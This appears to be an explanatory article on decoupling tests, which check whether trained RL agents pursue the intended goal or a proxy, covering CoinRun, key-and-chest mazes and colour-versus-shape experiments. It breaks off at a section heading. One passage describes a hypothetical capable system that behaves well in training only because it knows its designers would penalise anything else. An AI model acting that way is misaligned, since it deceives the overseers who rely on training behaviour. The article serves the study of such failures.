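# Decoupling tests: finding out whether a trained agent pursues the intended goal or a proxy

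## Why training can leave an agent's goal undetermined

Researchers use decoupling tests to find out whether a trained AI agent pursues the goal its designers intended or another goal that happened to earn the same rewards. During training, two features of the agent's surroundings always occurred together, so the agent could have done well by following either one. In the test, the experimenter separates the features and observes which one the agent's behaviour follows.

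The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Any collision is fatal. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin.

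Suppose an agent plays this game almost perfectly. Both "reach the coin" and "run right until the level ends" fairly describe what it has learned to do. The table gives the points that an agent would collect by following each rule perfectly. The coin is worth 10 points, as in later experiments with the Procgen version of CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games.

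| Level | "Reach the coin" | "Run right" |
|---|---|---|
| A training level, coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| A new level from the same generator, coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| A level with the coin moved off the runner's path | 10 | 0 |

The middle row of the table is easy to overlook. A program generates each CoinRun level from a number, so it can produce a practically endless supply. Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their agents on about two million different levels, then scored it on levels outside that set. This is a good way to detect an agent that has merely memorised its training levels. But it can't separate the two rules in the table, however many new levels it uses, because the same generator makes them and puts the coin in the same place.

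### The vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule, called the policy, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In CoinRun, the situation is the picture on the screen, and a neural network computes the policy. A level is one generated instance of the game, with its own layout and object positions. The training distribution is the mix of levels generated during training, and a distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and later use.

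Goals can go into the same language. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, treat a goal simply as a reward function $R$, and measure how well a policy $\pi$ serves that goal in a level $\theta$ by its expected return:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes late rewards worth less than early ones. In CoinRun only one term of the sum is nonzero. The original CoinRun experiments used $\gamma = 0.999$, and the coin took between 50 and 500 steps to reach, so a reward of 10 contributes between 9.5 and 6.1 to the return. On a training level the coin-seeker and the right-runner can take the same route to the same spot, in which case their returns are identical.

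The intended goal is the reward function that the designers want the agent to pursue, here one that rewards getting the coin. A proxy goal is a different reward function that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training, such as one that rewards reaching the end of the level. A distinguishing level is one where an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy and still do badly on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that training on any other level gives no signal against the proxy, because every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

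Training can leave the goal undetermined even when a few levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Suppose the coin is off the runner's path in one training level out of a hundred. An agent that always runs right then loses about one per cent of the available reward, and a training process that gets within one per cent of the best possible score may well stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if distinguishing levels are rare enough compared with the shortfall allowed in training, some policy that pursues the proxy in every level will still score within that shortfall.

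Training searches for network parameters that score well on the training data. If two settings of the parameters both score well but behave differently elsewhere, the score does not determine which one training finds. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the outcome to inductive biases, meaning a learning system's tendency to favour some solutions over others, and to accidents such as the network's random starting values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect an agent to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or is satisfied more often along the way. "Run right" plausibly relies on simpler features, since a policy can follow it without recognising a coin.

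An agent's goal can be undetermined by the reward without being random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on mazes that held one rewarded object at a time, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes that held two objects, with 276 different pairings. The reward in training had not favoured either object. The researchers used some of the pairings to fit a single score for each object for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, so something other than the reward was determining the choice fairly consistently.

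### Wrong goal, lost ability or wrong reward

An agent may do badly after a distribution shift because it can no longer act competently. This is a capability failure, and it is little evidence of what the agent's goal is. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind showed both a capability failure and a misgeneralized goal in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it had to discover afresh each time. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved through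 the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the partner into repeated penalties, although it could observe the negative rewards. It finished with a reward well below the 0 or 1 that an idle or random agent would usually have got. Safety researchers worry more about misgeneralized goals than about capability failures in large part because a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing.

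Even a reward that matches the designers' intention can leave an agent's goal undetermined. If CoinRun's designers had rewarded distance travelled to the right, the reward would have been misspecified, and an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing exactly what it was rewarded for. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) stresses that the game rewards the agent if and only if it collects the coin, so the reward matched the intention. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the feedback was correct but underspecified, because the rewards were all accurate and still consistent with more than one goal.

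Langosco and colleagues suggest scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. A high score suggests that the reward was misspecified, because it favours behaviour the designers didn't want, while a low score suggests that the agent's goal misgeneralized. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin to illustrate misgeneralization. For misspecification, it cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers correct more often.

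The check requires knowing what the reward would have been, which can be hard to establish outside games. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Perhaps the raters had seen few harmful requests, and the model had learned to answer any question informatively when its designers wanted that only for harmless ones. In that case its goal misgeneralized. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the tips, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. Bengio and colleagues note that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and it then also generalizes badly.

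### Why the experimenter has to intervene

The training record cannot show what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else, because the coin was in the same place in every episode. Watching the agent more closely, or for more episodes of the same kind, would therefore not settle which goal it pursues.

An intervention, as the term is used in causal inference, helps. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a set of variables with arrows showing which influence which. A distribution shift replaces the rule that sets one or more of the variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. In CoinRun, the generator puts the coin at the end of the level. The experimenter changes this rule so that the coin appears at a random spot the character can reach, and keeps the layouts, enemies, controls and trained network the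 same. If the agent takes the same route wherever the coin is, the coin was not guiding it.

Decoupling tests are needed when a training environment has what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. In their example, a model learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Showing the model code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot would separate these two goals, as moving the coin does in the maze.

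Keeping everything else fixed matters as much as making the change. Turning the sphere agent's view upside down disturbed so much that the agent could no longer act sensibly, so its behaviour didn't show whether its goal involved the spheres or the partner. Even a careful experimenter rarely changes exactly one thing. Moving the coin, for example, puts it in an unfamiliar place and also leaves an end wall with no coin beside it, which the agent has never seen either.

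*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder version of the problem, involving two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does what its designers want. The other has a different goal but behaves well in training because it knows that its designers would penalise anything else. The two systems behave identically in training because the second is deliberately doing what its designers want, not because of an accidental feature of the training environment, such as where a coin was placed.

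### Where the test came from

In 2019, before the experiments were run, Evan Hubinger, then doing research at OpenAI, proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives differ. He called the proposal "objective unidentifiability" in his list *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. In September of that year he worked it out for mazes. The agent would learn on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and would then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might get lost, find the exit as intended, or competently navigate to the arrow instead.

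In Hubinger's maze, the place is the intended goal and the object is the proxy, whereas in CoinRun it is the other way round. Nothing on the screen shows which goal is the intended one, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

Matthew Barnett followed within days with a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns its reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that simply gathers keys will do well. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. Barnett compared this with the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce but often harms them now that it is not.

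Hubinger foresaw an objection to any such experiment. If the experimenter deliberately builds a training environment in which two goals coincide, it is hardly surprising that the agent sometimes learns the wrong one. He thought this observation captured a good part of the problem, but he still wanted environments natural enough to show that the effect was not an artefact. CoinRun partly meets this demand, because its designers put the coin at the end of every level for a study of memorisation and did not plan to create a proxy.

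Langosco and colleagues released the first demonstrations in 2021 and published them in 2022, crediting Barnett and Hubinger for the mazes. Their CoinRun agent generally ignored the moved coin and carried on to the end of the level. They described its goal as "move right", but conceded that other descriptions might fit, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. Shah and colleagues are similarly cautious about the word "goal". By their definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal. A reader of any decoupling test therefore has to ask what the agent's behaviour tracks once the features no longer occur together, and whether knowing that amounts to knowing the agent's goal.

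## Choosing the rival goals and the situations that separate them

Before running any tests, the experimenter needs a list of goals that would each explain the agent's success in training. For CoinRun, these might be to reach the coin, reach the end of the level, keep moving right, or go to the tall wall. The experimenter then writes down what an agent with each goal would do in each candidate test level. If the coin sits on a ledge away from the direct route, an agent seeking the coin will leave the route, while an agent with any of the other goals will run past. This level separates the coin goal from the other three, but doesn't separate those three from one another. Telling "keep moving right" from "go to the tall wall" requires another level, such as one whose end wall the agent can pass through.

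A complete list of candidate goals is possible only in very small worlds. In one experiment on a grid of squares, Langosco and colleagues allowed one candidate goal for every square the agent could reach. They concede that in larger environments it is generally hard to say which goals to consider and how plausible each one is. The list should also leave out goals such as "do exactly what this agent does", which fits any behaviour and predicts nothing new. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is the first version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. It excludes this goal by defining an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour.

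Their experiments suggest three places to look for rival goals. A simple movement may be enough to earn the reward, as moving right is in CoinRun. The rewarded object may have several visible features, such as a colour and a shape, and the agent may need only one of them to find it. Or the agent may have to complete an intermediate step, such as collecting keys to open chests, and may come to pursue that step for its own sake.

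### When a level distinguishes two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give exact definitions for the choice of levels. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal and $\Pi$ the set of all possible policies. As before, $V$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

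The left-hand side is the set of policies that do best by the proxy, and the right-hand side is the set that do best by the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, then, nobody can pursue the proxy perfectly without also pursuing the intended goal perfectly. Now let $B$ be the highest return on the intended goal that any policy can get in the level. For a number $C\geq 0$, the level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy $\pi$ in the left-hand set satisfies

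$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < B - C$$

This means at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese 3 steps to the left and the corner of the maze 5 steps to the right. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy gives 1 for reaching the corner for the first time. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives on step $d$ is worth $0.9^{d-1}$, so the best possible return on the intended goal is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, from going straight to the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner and never turns back gets 0 on the intended goal, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.81. The table adds a mouse that visits the corner and then reaches the cheese on step 13. The last column uses a discount of 0.999, as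 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

| Route | Corner return, discount 0.9 | Cheese return, discount 0.9 | Cheese return, discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese | 0 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| To the corner, then stay | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| To the corner, then back to the cheese | 0.656 | 0.282 | 0.988 |

Both routes through the corner are optimal for the proxy, but they do very differently on the intended goal. The category is called "possibly" distinguishing because a level belongs in it if even one proxy-seeker does badly on the intended goal, though others may lose little. At a discount of 0.999, the mouse that comes back from the corner loses only about 0.01. Recording the route as well as the reward is useful, because it is hard to tell from the reward alone that the mouse went to the corner first.

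Every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing when $C = 0$, but some levels are neither when $C$ is larger. For example, if the most that any perfect corner-seeker can lose in a level is 0.05, that loss is too large for the level to be non-distinguishing and too small for it to be 0.1-distinguishing.

Now suppose the cheese is on the only route to the corner, 3 steps to the right, and the corner is still 5 steps to the right. If the episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese, every perfect corner-seeker collects the cheese on step 3 and gets the full 0.81, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the episode ends at the cheese, as it does in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no mouse can reach the corner. All policies then tie at zero on the proxy, including one that stands still and gets no cheese, so the level formally counts as distinguishing. It is still useless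 for this test, because a mouse heading for the corner and a mouse heading for the cheese do the same thing. Test designers therefore need to write down what each kind of agent would do, even when a level meets the formal definition.

The definitions also treat the two goals unequally, because they are meant to identify levels where training would discourage the proxy. A test can use other levels too. In the version where the episode continues after the mouse reaches the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing, but a mouse that eats the cheese and stays there is clearly not seeking the corner. If the mouse goes on to the corner, that is much weaker evidence of its goal, because a cheese-seeker would have nothing left to gain and might wander anywhere.

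A level can fail to separate the two goals even when the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build their mazes by giving each square a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, which sometimes leaves the cheese walled off. Every policy then scores zero on the intended goal, so no policy does worse than another. They accept this imprecision and classify levels only by whether the cheese is away from the corner. Someone testing a single agent on a few dozen levels would do better to check that the mouse can reach the cheese without crossing the corner, and the corner without crossing the cheese.

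### Moving or removing an object

Moving an object separates goals about the object from goals about its usual place. If the agent follows the object to new places, it doesn't depend on the old one. If it keeps going to the old place, it could be relying on the walls there, the direction from the start or the distance from the start.

An agent may also run into the relocated object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in 5-by-5 mazes. They put a visible target and an invisible object in each maze, and an agent heading for the target stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. So an agent that ignores coins will still collect some, and the experimenter needs to estimate how many before treating them as evidence that the agent pursues coins.

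Removing an object shows whether its presence makes a difference. Langosco and colleagues used this method on their CoinRun agent's critic. The critic was a second output of the network, alongside the policy, and estimated how much reward was still to come. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

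Removing the coin is harder to interpret when the test measures behaviour. Suppose an agent runs right as usual in a level with no coin. It may never have pursued coins, or it may pursue a coin when it sees one and otherwise fall back on a habit that has usually led to one. Such habits do seem to exist. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects in a maze invisible, some of their agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, whereas random movement took 96. They don't know what method these agents were using. Taking the usual route in a level with no coin is therefore weak evidence against coin-seeking, and a level with the coin in plain view away from its usual place is a better test.

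### Putting two cues in conflict

Suppose an agent reliably follows an object wherever it is moved. The agent may be recognising the object by its colour, its shape or something else, and moving the object again won't show which. The experimenter can instead let the agent choose between two new objects, each with different features of the original.

Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so that no fixed location could serve as a proxy. To test whether it was following colour or shape, they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version of the paper, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross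 the red line.

It is less clear that the agent did anything wrong. Every object that earned a reward in training was both yellow and a line, so the rewards were consistent with either goal, collecting yellow objects or collecting lines. Langosco and colleagues call the result a failure only if the agent is meant to collect lines. If its designers wanted yellow objects instead, $R$ and $\tilde{R}$ in the notation above would swap, and the same behaviour would count as success rather than misgeneralization.

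Designers sometimes have a definite intention that the training data fails to express. Someone who trains a robot to pick up ripe tomatoes, all of them red, can say in advance that it should not pick up a red ball. But nobody has an obvious reason to prefer red lines to yellow gems, and if the designers never considered the question, there may be no intention for the agent to violate. The experiment then measures an inductive bias, which is still worth knowing. Before calling the result goal misgeneralization, the experimenter also has to decide what the agent was meant to do, and should decide this before seeing the result.

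The same difficulty affects attempts to remove the problem through training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward is available in the levels that distinguish the goals. They acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, at the University of Bath, found a flaw in the original test with the yellow line. The game draws a 512 by 512 pixel image but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a large maze, each square is then only 2 or 3 pixels wide, and thin objects can vanish. In their sample of levels, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. They call the original result "relatively weak" for this reason.

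This flaw probably accounts for part of the agent's apparent preference for gems, but not all of it. Suppose an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. With those rates of visibility, it would end up at the gem $0.5 + 0.5\times(0.8-0.5) = 0.65$ of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the trained agent.

To test the preference properly, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends, where the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. For the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that set each network's starting weights and training levels. They tested every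 agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Because agents sometimes touched an object by accident, they counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it.

Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference, although they navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed. Anyone who had happened to test with a green line instead of a red one might have concluded that agents often generalize by shape.

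Their proposed explanation is based on how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only one channel. The table shows what would be visible in each channel against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
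|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the agent can see both objects and may well choose the line. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the opposite. In the main experiment, most agents favoured the gem over the red line, and the researchers suspect that the textured backgrounds made the channels unequally useful. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

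They also offered the new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. But the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

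Another experiment doesn't fit the explanation well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected these agents to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain it. The choice of channel seems to account for much of the apparent preference for colour, but some other difference between the agents matters too.

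The feature an agent actually uses may be missing from the list of rival goals in a conflict test. For example, "bright in the green channel" is not quite colour or shape, the two options a person looking at the screen would be likely to list. Using several colours for the conflicting object would help to expose such a feature, as would checking what is visible at the agent's resolution. It is also worth training with several seeds. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing only that agent would have given a very misleading picture of what the training usually produces.

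A designer can also deliberately bias the agent toward the proxy. In a maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call Cheese on a Dish, the cheese sits on a dish in nearly all training levels, but the two are in different places in the test. The agent sees the maze as a set of layers, each marking where one kind of object is. The researchers gave the cheese one layer and the dish six identical ones, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. This makes misgeneralization easier to produce and so easier to study, but an agent's preference for the dish in such a maze doesn't show what it would have learned if the two objects had been represented more equally.

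### Changing the proportions

Relocation, removal and conflicting cues change which objects the agent sees or where it sees them. A test can also change the proportions of familiar objects, which can separate a goal from a means of achieving it. Koch and colleagues did this with Barnett's maze, where each chest the agent opens earns a reward and uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests.

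The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying until the episode ended. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

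The two goals differ only in degree here. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent can open at most 3 chests in either. Even in the training levels, an agent that overvalues keys will collect them slightly too early. In a test level, it may lose nothing if the keys lie on the shortest path through the chests. The researchers therefore call the training levels only approximately non-distinguishing and the test levels only approximately distinguishing.

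A surplus of keys also doesn't show whether the agent values keys for themselves or just hasn't learned that it can have too many, since in training it never had a reason to stop collecting. An agent that wanted only to open chests, but acted as though keys were always scarce, might also gather far too many. The agent's pursuit of the keys on the inventory display fits valuing keys for themselves rather better, because it already held those keys and still had chests to open.

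Whichever explanation is right, the reward is an insensitive measure of the behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour to fetch a useless key lowers the value of the next chest by only 1 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tracked how many keys the agent was carrying. This count shows the excess directly, because no agent can use more than three keys in their test levels.

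## Running and scoring the test: moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained each of their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. In every training level, the coin lay next to the end wall, and touching it ended the episode. For the test, they put the coin at a random place that the character could reach and gave the agents no further training.

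### How the agent learned

The agent's network takes one image of the screen as input and has no memory of earlier images. It outputs a policy, here called the actor, and an estimate of the discounted future reward, called the critic.

The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the critic to judge the actor's choices. In its simplest form, the judgement on a single step is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

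where $r_t$ is the reward on that step and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 8.0 before a jump and 8.5 after it. The jump itself earns nothing, so $\delta_t = 0 + 0.999\times 8.5 - 8.0 \approx 0.49$. The number is positive, so training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. PPO combines these judgements over many steps, and it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update. The critic learns too, by adjusting its estimates towards the rewards that actually follow.

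In CoinRun, the reward is zero on every step but the last, so when the agent is far from the coin, the actor learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's estimate. After training, the actor alone determines what the agent does.

### What counts as a failure

Agents trained with ten different random seeds all tended to run past the moved coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report that a CoinRun model other researchers had trained and published behaved the same way, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

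The reward is a poor record of these episodes, because very different events earn the same number of points:

| What happens in a test level | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves its route to fetch the coin | 10 |
| The agent runs into the coin on its way right | 10 |
| The agent passes the coin and reaches the end | 0 |
| The agent dies, or gets stuck, before reaching either | 0 |

Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck before reaching either.

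An agent that reaches the end of a test level without the coin can look stuck, because the episode continues until the agent dies, touches the coin or runs out of time, which in the original game happens after 1,000 steps. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and recorded an agent that dodges monsters, passes the coin and then earns nothing before time runs out. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is visible behind it. A program that checked only whether the agent was still making progress would record this as getting stuck, even though the agent has finished the level by the proxy goal. The scorer therefore needs to know where the agent stopped.

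Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on levels where the coin was usually at the end, as in training, and goal misgeneralization on levels where it was in a random place. The first measurement shows whether an agent can still play the ordinary game. But because the two failure rates come from different levels, they don't add up to 100 per cent with the rate of coin collection, and this can mislead. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 50 per cent of the test levels. One reaches the end without it in 45 per cent and dies in 5 per cent, while the other reaches the end without it in 30 per cent and dies in 20 per cent. The second agent has a much lower rate of goal misgeneralization, although it is no better at getting coins. Reporting all the outcomes from the same test levels would avoid this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly do so in their mazes by scoring each agent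 in the test levels on the proxy goal as well as the intended one.

### How many coins would a blind agent collect?

An agent that collects the coin by accident appears to have succeeded. Touching the coin also ends the episode, so nobody sees whether the agent would otherwise have carried on to the right.

To estimate how often an agent gets the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would capture an invisible coin. This gave them the failure rate to expect from a policy that ignores the coin. Their trained agents failed less often than that, even when the coin was at the end of every training level.

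This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the agent generally ignores the coin completely. An agent that ignored the coin should match the baseline, so the coin seems to have made some difference. The agent may respond weakly to coins close to its route, or a coin in an unfamiliar place may disturb its movements, so that it touches the coin more often by chance or dies more often before reaching the end.

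Two other groups compared a trained agent with a blind one, using different baselines:

| Study | What the trained agent was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The expected capture rate for an invisible coin | The trained agent missed the coin less often |
| Shah and colleagues | The same agent in levels with an invisible coin | Nearly identical rewards |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A simple rule that always moves right, sometimes jumping | 59.13 per cent of coins for the agent, 55.50 per cent for the rule |

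The comparison by Shah and colleagues is the easiest to interpret, because only the coin's visibility changes. They averaged over ten random seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. They concluded that the agent was hitting coins by chance on its way to the end. But their agent differed from the original one of Langosco and colleagues. It had a memory, learned by a different algorithm and trained on about 100 million levels instead of 100,000, so it may have been less responsive to coins.

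Armstrong and colleagues tested their trained agent on 50,000 levels. If they ran the simple rule on as many, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, so the choice of levels can hardly explain it. But the simple rule differs from the trained agent in more than not seeing the coin. It switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, whatever is in front of it. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer will run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole gap, and their recordings of the agent passing coins support this explanation. The gap is also compatible with better survival plus a slight attraction to coins.

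A score of 59 per cent is hard to interpret without also knowing what an agent that does pursue coins would get. Armstrong and colleagues, most of them outside researchers working with staff of the company Aligned AI, were testing a method for correcting the agent's goal. Their corrected agent explored some test levels without receiving any reward, and the method produced two candidate goals that fitted its earlier training. After a human had indicated the right one, the agent trained on it and then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. So the useful part of the scale runs from about 55 to at least 72, and the original agent is roughly a fifth of the way up it:

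$$\frac{59.13-55.50}{71.70-55.50}\approx 0.22$$

Some or all of the agent's advantage may come from surviving longer, so we can't conclude that it pursued the coin in a fifth of the levels. But someone who saw only the 59 per cent might have concluded that the agent usually pursues coins.

The baseline also depends on how the experimenter places the coin. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. A coin on the ground is likely to be in the agent's path, but one on a high ledge may not be. Each version of the test therefore needs its own baseline, and the most informative levels are those where the blind agent misses the coin.

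These results suggest that the agent usually runs past a coin that is not in its way, and that any attraction to the coin is weak compared with its tendency to go right. They do not establish that the agent ignores the coin.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels, from 0 to 20 per cent. They tested every agent with the coin always placed at random. Random placement in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that random placement in 2 per cent of levels cut the failures to about a third.

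These agents had seen levels like the test levels, so the experiment now shows how much evidence against the proxy training has to supply, rather than how an agent generalizes to something entirely new. If an episode lasts between 50 and 500 steps, the agent would play between 400,000 and 4 million episodes during training. With the coin placed randomly in two per cent of them, about 8,000 to 80,000 episodes would provide that evidence.

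Even so, the reward at stake was small. If a right-runner misses about 45 per cent of displaced coins, as the simple rule of Armstrong and colleagues did, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of the available reward when 2 per cent of coins are displaced. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows that some proxy-seeking policy can persist despite a shortfall like this, but not that training will produce one, and in CoinRun it mostly didn't. The amount of variety needed to prevent proxy-seeking differs between environments, and an agent trained in mazes kept to its proxy despite much more variety.

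adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the coin was moved in more training levels. He wondered whether the agent had learned that going right wasn't enough before it could do anything more complicated. This is a guess, but it is a reason to check for both capability and goal failures after any such change in training.

Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin in many levels but only by a little, placing it 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along. Agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the left-hand part, where they had never seen one. Even this narrow range was apparently enough to make the coin a better guide to the reward than the end of the level.

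### Making the end wall permeable

Moving the coin does not distinguish an agent that learned to run right from one that learned to go to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the character walk through the wall.

An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back if it goes through by mistake, while an agent that runs right should keep going. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This is strong evidence that the wall is not the actor's goal, and it is the basis for describing that goal as "move right".

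An agent approaching the wall from the left has to move right whichever goal it has, and momentum or a slow reaction could carry it through, so passing through the wall is not very surprising in itself. The agent's failure to turn back is more telling, but this evidence is also limited. The agent acts only on the current picture, so once the wall had left the screen, it would have had no record of having passed one.

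The agent also never had to stop at a wall during training, because the coin lay next to the wall and touching it ended the episode. The agent may have something like a destination far to the right, or it may just have a habit of pressing right while avoiding danger. Either would explain what happened at the permeable wall. A level where the only way to the right begins with a long detour to the left would help to distinguish the two, provided the agent had managed such detours in training.

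### When the actor and the critic disagree

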